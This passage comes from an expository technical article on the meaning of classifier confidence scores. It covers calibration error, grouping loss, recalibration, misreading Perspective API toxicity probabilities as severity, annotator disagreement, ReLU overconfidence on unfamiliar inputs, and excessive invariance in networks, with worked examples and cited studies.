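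That gain depended entirely on rounding. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the cases, and Sun and colleagues let the user choose only from a fixed list of evenly spaced thresholds. A user who stored the exact probabilities and could set the threshold anywhere could have automated just as many cases without changing the temperature.

For models whose probabilities are unavailable, Sun and colleagues asked ten narrower questions about each case and combined the answers with a small trained model. This raised the median number of levels from 6 to 228 and cut the largest group of tied cases from 58 to 3 per cent. But it ranked the cases better than a single stated confidence in only 4 of the 25 combinations, and it required ten times as many model calls.

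## What a calibrated confidence says about an input

A confidence of 0.99 is useful to a doctor only if the classifier is correct about 99 times in 100 when it gives that number. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct at every level of confidence.

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions of this requirement. Top-class calibration covers only the confidence in the predicted class, while full calibration covers the whole list of probabilities. Under full calibration, among all eyes given probabilities of 0.09 for normal, 0.67 for pre-plus and 0.24 for plus, about 9 per cent must be normal, 67 per cent pre-plus and 24 per cent plus. Swapping the probabilities of "normal" and "plus" for every eye the classifier labels "pre-plus" would not change top-class calibration, but full calibration would usually fail.

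Both versions describe groups of inputs that share a score, but not how much the inputs within a group differ.

### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b - confidence_b|,

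where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. The table works this out for 100 made-up predictions.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
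| 0.8 to 0.9 | 20 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.022 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 40 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.048 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.091. This classifier is mostly overconfident, with an average confidence of 83 per cent and an accuracy of 75 per cent.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. The confidence is too low in the lowest bin and too high in the next. If we merge the two, the errors nearly cancel, and the ECE falls to 0.081 although no prediction has changed. Wide bins therefore bias the estimate downwards.

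Narrow bins cause the opposite problem, because each contains few predictions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier makes ten predictions with a confidence of 0.9. It will not always get exactly nine right, so the measured gap between its confidence and its accuracy averages 0.07. With 1,000 predictions in the bin, the average gap is about 0.008.

A low ECE also doesn't make a classifier useful. Half of all inputs in the gradual example are "high", so a program that ignores x and always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Training can make a network somewhat more like this program. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement* (Singh, Bay and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which label smoothing lowered a network's ECE from 4.80 to 3.93 per cent, but also lowered the chance that a correct prediction had a higher confidence than an incorrect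 one from 90 to 78 per cent.

### How well current models are calibrated

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that image classifiers of the time, such as ResNet and DenseNet, were systematically overconfident. They proposed temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single temperature chosen on separate data.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer image classifier designs were underconfident, rather than overconfident, on ordinary ImageNet photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2 per cent of the time and had an ECE of 0.094. An older network, the Vision Transformer, was less accurate (81.8 per cent) but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021.

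These findings may not carry over to medicine. Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers on four biomedical image datasets, whether the designs were old or new.

Models that give text answers to questions about medical images are still overconfident. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.18 to 0.22 for two sizes of the model Qwen3-VL. Recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's confidence using separate labelled data, reduced them to 0.10 to 0.12, with little difference between recalibration methods.

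In the largest comparison of recalibration methods, Berta and colleagues ran nearly 2,000 experiments, each combining a model with a data set. For image models with two classes, more than four in five recalibration methods scored at least as well as the original probabilities. For older kinds of model trained on tabular data, such as random forests, no method consistently improved on the original probabilities.

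### Different patients with the same score

*Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a calibrated classifier that gives everyone in a group a cancer risk of 0.6. Because the classifier is calibrated, 60 per cent of the group have cancer. But the group might consist of two equal subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20 per cent do. The score would then match the rate for the whole group but be too low for everyone in the first subgroup and too high for everyone in the second.

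Perez-Lebel and colleagues separate the two kinds of error by adding a third probability, C, to the score S and the true probability Q. C is the actual frequency of the class among all inputs with the same score, which equals the average of Q over those inputs. A calibrated classifier has S = C, but Q can still vary around C.

Let Y be 1 if a person has cancer and 0 otherwise. The Brier score is the average squared difference between S and Y. Writing E for an average over all inputs, we can split it into three parts:

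E[(S-Y)²] = E[(S-C)²] + E[(C-Q)²] + E[Q(1-Q)].

The parts are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. The cross terms average to zero because the mean of Y for a given input is Q, and the mean of Q for a given score is C. The irreducible loss comes from uncertainty that remains even when the whole input is known, so no classifier can remove it.

If the two cancer subgroups are equally large, Q differs from the score by 0.4 in each, so the grouping loss is 0.4², or 0.16. The irreducible loss is 0 in the first subgroup and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in the second, which averages to 0.08. The calibration loss is 0, so the Brier score is 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24. Two thirds of this error would disappear if the classifier could distinguish the subgroups. Giving everyone a score of 0.7 would add a calibration loss of 0.01 and leave the other two losses unchanged.

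The harm from a grouping loss depends on the decision. If both kinds of error do 1 unit of harm, as in the earlier treatment example, a doctor who sees only the score treats everyone, with an average harm of 0.40. A doctor who can distinguish the subgroups treats only the first, with an average harm of 0.10. If missing a cancer instead does 9 units of harm, the treatment threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.1, both doctors treat everyone, and the grouping loss does no harm.

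Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, calculate how small this cost can be when only the grouping loss is known. If C is above the treatment threshold t, the harm added by the grouping loss is at least

U × (grouping loss - (1-C)(C-t)),

or zero if this is negative. U is the sum of the harms from the two kinds of error. With equal harms, the formula gives 2 × (0.16 - 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.24, compared with an actual cost of 0.30. With the lower threshold it gives zero. A hospital could use such limits to decide whether a calibrated model needs further work.

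High accuracy does not rule out grouping loss either. In the gradual example, a classifier could output 0.86 for every input above x = 0.5 and 0.14 for every input below. It would be calibrated, and no classifier that uses x could be more accurate. But Q ranges from 0.5 to 0.99 among the inputs that score 0.86, and the grouping loss is 0.020.

### Estimating the grouping loss

We can calculate the grouping loss in these examples because we know Q. A real photograph usually has only one label, and we can't tell from one label how probable it was. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower limit on the grouping loss by looking for groups of inputs that have similar scores but different success rates.

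They first divide the test data in half, with the same distribution of confidence in each half, and sort the predictions into 15 confidence bins of equal width. In each bin, they train a decision tree on one half of the data. The tree splits cases by whether a chosen activation in the layer just before the output is above or below a threshold, to find regions where the classifier is right unusually often or unusually rarely.

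To avoid overfitting, they then measure the share of correct predictions in each region on the other half of the data.

Suppose the tree divides one bin's 100 test predictions into two regions of 50. The classifier is right 40 times in one region and 30 times in the other, so its accuracy is 0.8 in the first and 0.6 in the second. Each is 0.1 from the bin's average of 0.7, so the variance between regions is 0.010.

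This figure is too high, partly because chance would make the measured shares differ even if the true success rate were 0.7 in both regions. Subtracting the expected effect of chance, about 0.002, leaves 0.008.

The other correction is for binning. A bin of width 1/15 contains slightly different scores, and the success rate should vary with them even if the classifier has no grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues fit a smooth calibration curve, calculate its variance within the bin, and subtract that as well. For a calibrated classifier with evenly spread scores, this variance is 1/(12 × 15²), or about 0.0004, which leaves 0.0077 in this bin. The estimate is the average over all bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each.

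The correction would be much larger with wider bins. Sorting the exact values of Q in the gradual example into two bins, split at 0.5, would give binned scores of 0.86 and 0.14. The uncorrected grouping loss would be 0.020, although the true value for the original scores is zero. Binning tends to make calibration loss look too small and grouping loss too large.

The result is still only a lower limit, because inputs inside one region can also have different values of Q.

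### Grouping loss in trained networks

Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They had too few images per class to study each class separately, so they examined only whether the network's top prediction was right. The main test set, ImageNet-R, shows familiar objects in forms such as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami. They also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether a question belonged to a given topic, using the five topics from its training and five new ones.

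The table gives the estimated losses in squared-error units, first before and then after recalibration.

| Model and test data | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ImageNet-R | 29.0% | 0.017, 0.000 | 0.036, 0.039 |
| ViT B-16, ImageNet-R | 30.1% | 0.044, 0.000 | 0.019, 0.021 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet-R | 12.6% | 0.063, 0.000 | 0.003, 0.003 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ordinary ImageNet | 82.1% | 0.028, 0.000 | 0.002, 0.002 |
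| BART, familiar topics | 88.2% | 0.026, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 |
| BART, new topics | 71.1% | 0.091, 0.000 | 0.015, 0.015 |

Recalibration removed nearly all the calibration loss. Across the 15 image classifiers, it changed the estimated grouping loss on ImageNet-R by at most 0.003.

A variance of 0.039 is a standard deviation of about 0.2, so after recalibration, ConvNeXt Tiny's confidence on a given ImageNet-R picture typically differed from its true chance of being right by at least 20 percentage points. On inspection, the regions seemed to differ in how realistic the pictures were and in the type of rendition. For example, the networks were right more often than their confidence indicated on sketches, and less often on embroidery and tattoos.

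Another test used ordinary photographs with artificial damage. The grouping loss of ConvNeXt Tiny was 0.021 when every photograph had artificial snow and 0.008 when the type of damage varied at random. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest that the differences caused by the various types of damage partly cancelled each other out.

On data like the training data, the estimates were close to zero, ranging from -0.007 to 0.003 on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Estimates can be negative because the corrections can exceed the measured variance. These results give little evidence of grouping loss in that setting, but they don't rule it out, because the method only estimates a lower limit.

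Language models that write free-form answers also have grouping loss. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked two small open models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-7B, about birth dates, company founders and composers. They measured confidence by asking the model to state it or by checking whether repeated answers agreed. The calibration loss was larger than the estimated grouping loss in all 12 combinations of model, confidence method and question type.

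A low average loss can hide serious errors. For birth dates, Mistral-7B's confidence, estimated from repeated answers, was close to its overall accuracy, with a calibration loss of 0.013 and a grouping loss of 0.002. But its calibration was satisfactory for American and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. A small group has little effect on an average of squared errors. If the confidence is wrong by 0.3 for 2 per cent of cases, those cases add only 0.0018 to the loss.

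### Grouping loss as lost class information

The Brier score measures grouping loss as a variance. The cross-entropy loss, also called log loss, measures it in bits and ties it directly to mutual information. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that the grouping loss is then the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between Q and C, which is the extra loss from predicting C when the true probabilities are Q:

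grouping loss = E[Σ Q_k log₂(Q_k/C_k)],

where the sum runs over the classes k. The logarithm splits into two parts. The average of Σ Q_k log₂ Q_k is minus the conditional entropy H(Y|X).

For the other part, -E[Σ Q_k log₂ C_k], we can take one score at a time. C is the same for every input with that score, and Q averages to C. We can therefore replace Q_k with C_k, which gives H(Y|S), the uncertainty about the class when only the score is known. So

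grouping loss = H(Y|S) - H(Y|X) = I(X;Y) - I(S;Y).

Under log loss, grouping loss equals the information about the class that is lost between the input and the score. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's formula has a term of the same form for the last hidden layer.

The table applies this to four possible outputs in the gradual example, where x carries 0.54 bits of class information.

| Output | Calibration loss, bits | Grouping loss, bits | Class information, bits |
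|---|---|---|---|
| Q itself, s(10(x-0.5)) | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Overconfident curve, s(20(x-0.5)) | 0.109 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 0.86 or 0.14 | 0 | 0.116 | 0.42 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 |

The overconfident curve and the two-valued output have almost the same total log loss (0.570 and 0.577 bits), but recalibration can reduce only the curve's loss. The curve retains all the class information, and dividing its logits by 2 turns it into Q. The two-valued output is already calibrated, and the 0.116 bits of class information it has lost cannot be recovered from it.

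### What neither loss measures

Suppose a classifier in the sharp example outputs 1 for every "high" input and 0 for every "low" one. It is perfectly calibrated, and its grouping loss is zero because Q is the same for all inputs with the same score. But the output carries only 1 bit of information about x, the same as the label.

Calibration loss and grouping loss compare probabilities of the class, so they are unaffected by any difference between inputs that leaves those probabilities unchanged. If two eyes both have a probability of plus disease very close to 1, a calibrated classifier with no grouping loss gives them nearly the same score, even if the disease is much more severe in one.

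In the gradual example, zero grouping loss guarantees that x can be recovered from the exact score. Q changes everywhere along x, so a score that preserves every difference in Q also preserves every difference in x. In real data, the guarantee is weak wherever Q is nearly flat.

Better calibration can reduce the information a score carries about an input's position. The trained classifier in the sharp example has a small calibration loss, about 0.024 bits, because its scores near the boundary are not close to 0 or 1. Perfect recalibration replaces every score above 0.5 with 1 and every score below 0.5 with 0. This removes the calibration loss, but it also reduces the two-decimal score's information about x from 2.0 bits to 1 bit.

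### What recalibration can and cannot restore

Many recalibration methods apply a one-to-one function to the score. Anyone who knows the function can undo it, so the old and new scores carry the same information about the class, x and everything else.

A function can change 0.86 and 0.14 to other numbers, but the output will still have only two values. Inputs at 0.51 and 0.90 will still share a score because the function receives the same number for both.

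A recalibration function that is not one-to-one can lose class information by merging scores. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the grouping loss then rises by the amount that C varies among the merged scores. In the sharp example, the grouping loss doesn't rise, because C is 1 for all the scores that become 1. In the gradual example, merging all the scores on each side of 0.5 loses 0.116 bits.

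Berta and colleagues found signs of this in their benchmark. Methods that bin the scores did well on ECE, but they often made the Brier score worse than before recalibration. Smooth functions generally did better. Berta and colleagues therefore rank methods by how much they improve the Brier score, which counts both the gain in calibration and any loss from merging.

A user with one decision to make may not need to recalibrate the scores. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* proves that moving the threshold works as well as recalibrating if the actual frequency of the outcome never falls as the score rises. If half of the patients who score 0.7 have the disease, a doctor who wants to treat above a true probability of 0.5 can treat above a score of 0.7. Neither method reduces the harm from grouping loss, because both use only the score.

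Reducing the grouping loss requires more information about the input. Chen and colleagues used a language model's internal representation of each question to divide the questions into groups, then recalibrated each group separately. This lowered both the Brier score and the grouping loss.

In *Improving Classifier Confidence Using Lossy Label-Invariant Transformations*, Jang, Lee and Weimer (2020) shrink or darken images and group them by how the classifier's output changes. The classifier should keep its prediction but become less confident, and the images that produced this response usually had the smallest calibration error. The other images needed more correction, so each group gets its own temperature.

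In the cancer example, a hospital that could distinguish the two subgroups would replace the shared score of 0.6 with 1.0 and 0.2, which would remove the whole grouping loss of 0.16. Distinguishing subgroups would not recover severity in the sharp example, because every subgroup of "high" inputs is 100 per cent "high", so recalibrating against the labels would give them all a score of 1. The hospital would need finer ratings to distinguish a mild case from a severe one.

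## When a confident output misdescribes the input

In the output "plus disease, 0.95", the number is an estimate of the chance that the label is correct. A doctor may also infer from it that the disease is severe, that her colleagues would make the same diagnosis, that the network learned from many eyes like this one, or that a photograph with very different vessels would have got a different answer, but even a good estimate doesn't guarantee any of these.

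### A high probability read as a high degree

Many websites and researchers score comments with Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It gives each comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.95 is easy to misread as "very toxic". Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study the service. Jigsaw will keep the service running until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

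Jigsaw explains the score differently. An archived copy of Perspective's home page, *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, defines it as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. According to a passage of the documentation that a GitHub user quoted, a score of 0.8 for the comment "You are an idiot" would mean that 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic.

The training labels fit this explanation. According to a copy of the documentation in ModsysML's *Google*, between three and ten people tag each comment as toxic or not, and the label is the share who tag it as toxic, so it does not record how toxic each person found the comment. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the model's output as a toxicity probability and reports training the model with a cross-entropy loss, so the output tends towards the average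 share for similar comments.

The share of raters who call a comment toxic can still rise with severity, up to a point. Suppose severity runs from 0 to 10, and each rater calls a comment toxic if its severity exceeds a personal threshold. If the thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, half of the raters call a comment of severity 3 toxic. The share is 84 per cent at severity 4, 98 per cent at severity 5 and practically 100 per cent at severity 9. Between 3 and 5 the share is a usable measure of severity, but above 5 it barely changes, even before softmax flattens it.

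A middling score can also hide a severe comment. If half the raters read a message as a joke and half read it as a death threat, the score is 0.5.

People's confidence shows a similar pattern. In *Emotion Ratings*, Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2021) asked three raters whether each of 700 sentences was emotional or neutral. The raters also scored their confidence and, for emotional sentences, the intensity, both from 1 to 3. All three called 304 of the sentences emotional. For these sentences, the rank correlation between each rater's confidence and intensity scores was 0.50, 0.58 and 0.64.

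Confidence is therefore only a partial guide to intensity. Low confidence was good evidence against a strong emotion, but high confidence did not show how strong the emotion was. None of the 304 sentences had the highest intensity and the lowest confidence, but some had the lowest intensity and the highest confidence. For instance, all three raters were certain that a polite remark about someone's "interesting life" expressed an emotion, but they rated the emotion as weak.

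The study used only three raters, all students with experience in this kind of work, and it measures human confidence rather than a network's. Troiano and colleagues also point out that if people mix up intensity and confidence when they label data, a model trained to predict emotional intensity may partly predict how sure the raters were.

Researchers can test whether a classifier's score measures degree by comparing it with people's direct ratings of degree. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test of Perspective on 219 excerpts from three American news programmes. Two people rated each excerpt on four ten-point scales, such as polite to rude, and the researchers averaged the ratings into one incivility score from 1 to 10.

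The correlation between these ratings and Perspective's scores was 0.51. Below a human rating of 6, Perspective's scores did not follow the differences people perceived. Above 6, the scores rose with incivility, mostly on excerpts from Fox News, where the incivility resembled the name-calling of online forums. Perspective gave low scores to sarcasm on MSNBC, including 0.12 for an excerpt that people rated 7.5 out of 10.

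Averaging did not remove these errors. People rated PBS as the most civil of the three programmes, but by Perspective's average score it was significantly less civil than MSNBC. The experiment can't show how much of the error comes from treating confidence as a measure of degree, because it also applies a model built for online comments to broadcast news and treats toxicity and incivility as the same thing.

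Hartmann and colleagues go further and argue that the score does not match severity, the prevalence of toxic comments or even the agreement among raters. One of their reasons is that Jigsaw normalises the scores against a data set in which half of the comments are toxic. On such a set, a calibrated score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that a comment is toxic. On a forum where one comment in 20 is toxic, the odds before reading the comment are 1 to 19. If the comments are otherwise similar, multiplying these odds gives a comment that scores 0.95 a 50 per cent chance of being toxic. By the same calculation, a score of 0.8 means a 17 per cent chance.

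The score for a given text has also changed over time. Hartmann and colleagues cite work by Pozzobon and colleagues, who rescored a large set of prompts with a later version of the service. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49 per cent. A researcher who treated the scores as degrees of toxicity would have had to conclude that the same sentences had become less toxic.

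The remedy is to measure severity separately. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a later version of the home page, lists "Severe Toxicity" as its own attribute. According to the documentation quoted on GitHub, this score is also a probability, so it works like the second yes-or-no question in ordinal classification, adding a higher threshold but not a continuous scale. Jigsaw later released a data set for measuring severity, in which people compared pairs of comments. *Which one is more toxic?* (2022) tests several models on it and argues that giving a single comment an absolute label is often tricky.

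### An ambiguous input with a confident label

Perspective's documentation, in ModsysML's copy, also treats middling scores as a sign that the model is uncertain. It suggests that a publisher with many moderators could spend extra time on comments that score between 0.3 and 0.7. But if a score of 0.5 means that half of all readers would find a comment toxic, the model could be quite confident in that estimate.

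*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) separates these two readings of a classifier's probability. The first is the chance that the classifier's answer is correct, which researchers test by measuring calibration over a collection of inputs. The second is the share of people who would choose that label for this particular input, which researchers test by collecting many labels for each input and comparing their distribution with the classifier's probabilities.

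An image's confidence score can differ depending on whether it means the chance that the classifier's answer is correct or the share of people who would choose that label. Suppose 60 per cent of people call a blurred animal a cat, 40 per cent call it a dog, and the test counts the majority's answer as correct. A classifier that reliably predicts the majority's answer should have a confidence of 1 on the first reading and 0.6 on the second. The reverse can happen with a rare animal. Every zoologist may agree on what it is, so the share is 1, while a classifier that has seen few examples is right only 60 per cent of the time.

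Calibration can miss an ambiguous input even when the test uses labels from individual people. Suppose that 90 images are clear, 10 are split 60 to 40, and a classifier gives the most popular label a probability of 0.96 every time. Against the label of one randomly chosen person per image, it is right 90 + 6 = 96 times in 100 on average. It is perfectly calibrated, but it overstates agreement on every ambiguous image by 36 percentage points. (This is a case of grouping loss.)

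Training makes such outputs more likely because most data sets record only one label per input, so an ambiguous image is labeled simply as a cat or a dog. When few training images are alike, a flexible network can fit each image's label separately, and its training loss keeps falling as its confidence in those labels approaches 1. Baan and colleagues note that a text classifier can at best learn the disagreement in its training labels, or produce some as a by-product of its limited capacity.

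In *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues compared image classifiers' uncertainty with people's. They collected more than 500,000 human judgements of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The resulting data set, CIFAR-10H, has about 50 judgements per image. Standard classifiers did not reproduce people's uncertainty. Training on the full distribution of human answers brought them closer to it and also made them more accurate on images from other data sets.

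CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so some of the disagreement comes from low resolution. The photographer may know that a blurred shape is a cat. CIFAR-10H records how people's labels divide on the small image, so it is the right standard for the second reading, but it doesn't measure whether the label is true.

In more recent digit experiments by Pavlovic and colleagues, soft labels improved calibration on difficult images, which suggests that networks can learn disagreement when the labels contain it. However, Ni, Fan and colleagues found in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?* (2025) that language models struggle to predict disagreement without seeing repeated labels, and that a form of training that generally improves reasoning made them worse at it. The second result resembles the finding that a judge model spreads its grades less widely after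 it has explained its reasoning.

The comparison needs many raters. If the true share is 60 per cent, the standard deviation of the observed share is 22 percentage points with five raters and 7 points with 50. Baan and colleagues add that researchers must also separate real differences of opinion from careless answers, and that a single distribution can misrepresent every group of raters it combines.

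Toxicity is a clear case. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) surveyed 17,280 people and found some disagreement about the toxicity of 85 per cent of the comments. People's answers varied with their own experience of harassment and with whether they belonged to a group that harassers often target. Suppose 90 per cent of a targeted group and 20 per cent of everyone else find a comment toxic. If the group makes up a tenth of the raters, the overall share is 27 per cent, far below the targeted group's 90 per cent.

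When hiring many raters is too expensive, asking raters how confident they are can help. In the study by Troiano and colleagues, raters who called a sentence emotional when another rater called it neutral tended to do so with low confidence. When the researchers counted a sentence as emotional only if a rater had marked it so with the highest confidence, agreement beyond chance was 0.39, where 1 is perfect. For the two lower confidence levels, it was close to zero.

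Baan and colleagues recommend using the class probabilities to represent the share of people who would choose each class, and estimating the chance of error separately. A second model could learn to predict the first model's errors from that model's probabilities and features of the input. A hospital could then distinguish eyes that experts would disagree about from eyes that the network is likely to get wrong. It might send the first kind to a panel and photograph the second kind again.

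### Inputs unlike the training data

A network can be confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. In ReLU networks, this follows partly from simple algebra.

Each ReLU is a straight line on either side of the point where it switches on, and sums of straight lines are straight lines. So in a ReLU network with a single input x, the graph of each logit against x is made of connected straight pieces, with a finite number of bends. After the last bend, the logit follows the same straight line however large x gets.

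Suppose that on this piece the logits are 6x - 3 for "high" and -4x + 2 for "low". The difference is 10x - 5, or 10(x - 0.5), the same as in the gradual example. The training inputs ran from 0 to 1, where the score for "high" reaches at most 0.993. If a faulty instrument reports x = 2, the difference is 15 and the score falls short of 1 by only 0.0000003. At x = 5 it falls short by about 3×10⁻²⁰. No training example supports this certainty, which comes entirely from extending the line past the training range.

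The argument also works with many inputs. In each region of the input space, the logit for class i is vᵢ·x + aᵢ, where vᵢ is a list of weights and aᵢ is a constant. Multiplying the whole input by α makes the difference between two logits

α(vᵢ - vⱼ)·x + (aᵢ - aⱼ).

Because the number of regions is finite, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves as α grows. From then on, the first term grows in proportion to α while the second stays fixed. The class with the largest vᵢ·x therefore outscores the others by a growing margin, and its probability approaches 1.

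In *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (2019), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% as the input moves away from the origin in almost every direction. Their proof assumes that no two classes have identical weights in any region where the network is linear. If two classes did, the difference between their logits would stay constant however far the input moved within that region.

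Temperature scaling moves the problem to more extreme inputs. Dividing the logits in the example by 10 lowers the score at x = 2 to 0.82, but the score at x = 10 is still above 0.9999.

The theorem describes inputs that grow without limit, but pixel brightness has a maximum, so the theorem does not prove that a network will be confident about every unfamiliar photograph. Hein and colleagues proposed training the network to give low confidence to random noise images and to the nearby inputs on which it would otherwise be most confident. This lowered confidence far from the training data, and the error rate on the original task stayed similar.

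A calibration test on familiar data cannot show whether a classifier is also confident on unfamiliar inputs. To find out, a hospital testing an eye-disease classifier would have to collect unfamiliar images, such as photographs from another camera, images of other eye diseases and pictures that are not of eyes, and count how many the classifier labels with high confidence. For text, Hede and colleagues tested Perspective on news excerpts, which were unfamiliar because it had learned from online comments. Words that are ordinary in news reports raised its scores, as did mentions of identities such as "Black", "gay" and "Muslim".

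The usual remedy is a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs before anyone relies on the label. Some detectors use the classifier's own uncertainty, and others measure how far an input's representation is from those of the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues reviewed both kinds in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) and found errors that neither larger models nor more data removed.

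A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs can be confident that an aeroplane is a dog if the picture happens to have a feature that separates dogs from cats. A detector based on uncertainty would then accept the aeroplane, but might flag a blurred cat that closely resembles the training data. A detector based on distance can also fail, because the features the network learned for separating cats from dogs may not separate either from aeroplanes. Combining the two kinds of detector, or training with examples of unfamiliar inputs, has not removed the mismatch between what the detectors measure and whether an input is unfamiliar.

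Even a good detector produces many false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If a detector flags 90 per cent of unfamiliar photographs and 5 per cent of familiar ones, and 100 photographs in 10,000 are unfamiliar, it flags 90 unfamiliar photographs and 495 familiar ones. Only about 15 per cent of the flagged photographs are therefore unfamiliar. A clinic might accept this if a doctor can check each flagged photograph quickly. The 10 unfamiliar photographs that the detector misses keep the label and confidence that the classifier gave them.

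### Different content, same output

Very different images can produce exactly the same logits. A classifier for a thousand categories reduces a photograph with more than 100,000 pixel values to a thousand numbers, so some images have to share an output. This is a problem when the images show different objects, rather than differing only in details such as lighting.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, examined this with an invertible network, one that can run backwards from its final representation to the input. The network turns an image of d numbers into d outputs. The first C outputs are the logits, one for each class, and softmax uses only these. The remaining d - C outputs hold everything else about the image. Together the two parts determine the image exactly, so the classifier loses information only at the softmax step,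 which leaves out the second part.

In one experiment, researchers combined a network's logits for one image with its remaining outputs for another, then ran the network backwards to produce a new image. The new image looked like the second but had exactly the logits of the first, so the network gave it the first image's class probabilities, although a person would have named a different object. This happened with both handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs.

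The network was about as accurate as the common network ResNet18. Its top answer was wrong on 29.5 per cent of ImageNet test photographs, compared with 30.4 per cent for ResNet18 and 24.7 per cent for the larger ResNet50. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same effect, with approximately equal logits, in an ordinary, non-invertible network.

They trace the problem to the cross-entropy loss. Write z_s for the logits and z_n for the remaining numbers. The information about the class Y then splits into two parts:

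I(Y;X) = I(Y;z_s) + I(Y;z_n|z_s).

Training increases the first part. Once the logits identify the class on the training data, the second part is zero and the loss gives no reason to include more evidence. Suppose every training photograph of an eye with plus disease shows vessels that are both wide and twisted. A network that measures only width can classify all the training photographs correctly. It will then give a new eye with wide but straight vessels the same output as an eye with wide, twisted ones, although a doctor would notice the difference.

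An artificial task shows that a classifier can be perfectly accurate in testing and still misdescribe some inputs. The inputs were points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, one with a radius of 1 and the other with a radius of 10, and the network had to say which sphere a point belonged to. It was 100 per cent accurate. Yet a point could move from the inner sphere to the outer one in some directions without changing the prediction. A second classifier, trained on the numbers the first one did not use, did not have this weakness in the same directions, so those numbers contained information about the class.

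This finding is compatible with the reconstructions by Teterwak and colleagues, whose generator recovered colours, textures and the general look of an object from the logits, because the two studies consider different sets of images. The generator produces a natural image that fits the logits, and the logits narrow the choice among natural images a good deal. Jacobsen and colleagues considered any image that fits, including images that a camera might never record. Their result shows what the output fails to rule out, but not how often ordinary photographs cause the error.

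Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested the same kind of invariance with people in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). In colour science, metamers are lights with different spectra that look the same. A model metamer is an artificial image or sound that produces nearly the same activations as a natural one at a chosen stage of a network. If the network discarded only the information that people discard, people would recognise the metamer as the same kind of thing as the natural image or sound.

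Volunteers sorted the images into 16 categories and identified words in speech recordings. They usually recognised metamers made to match an early stage of the network, but often could not recognise those made to match a late stage, even though the network still put them in the original category. This happened with many kinds of network, including some trained without category labels, so the loss function that Jacobsen and colleagues blame cannot be the only cause.

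Like people, other networks often failed to recognise a network's late-stage metamers. Each network had therefore learned to ignore some differences that people and other networks do not ignore. Training a network to resist small, deliberately misleading changes made its metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still recognised them less reliably than the network did.

Jacobsen and colleagues propose a different remedy for invertible networks. They train a second classifier to predict the class from z_n, and train the main network to make that classifier fail, which pushes all the evidence about the class into the logits. They prove that if this training succeeds completely, the logits keep all the class information that the image had in training, even after the data changes. The proof assumes that the change does not make z_n more informative about the class, and that knowing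 z_n does not make the logits more informative about the class than they are on their own. For networks that are not invertible, the results on metamers suggest comparing several networks trained in different ways, since an input that one network misdescribes may produce a different output in another.

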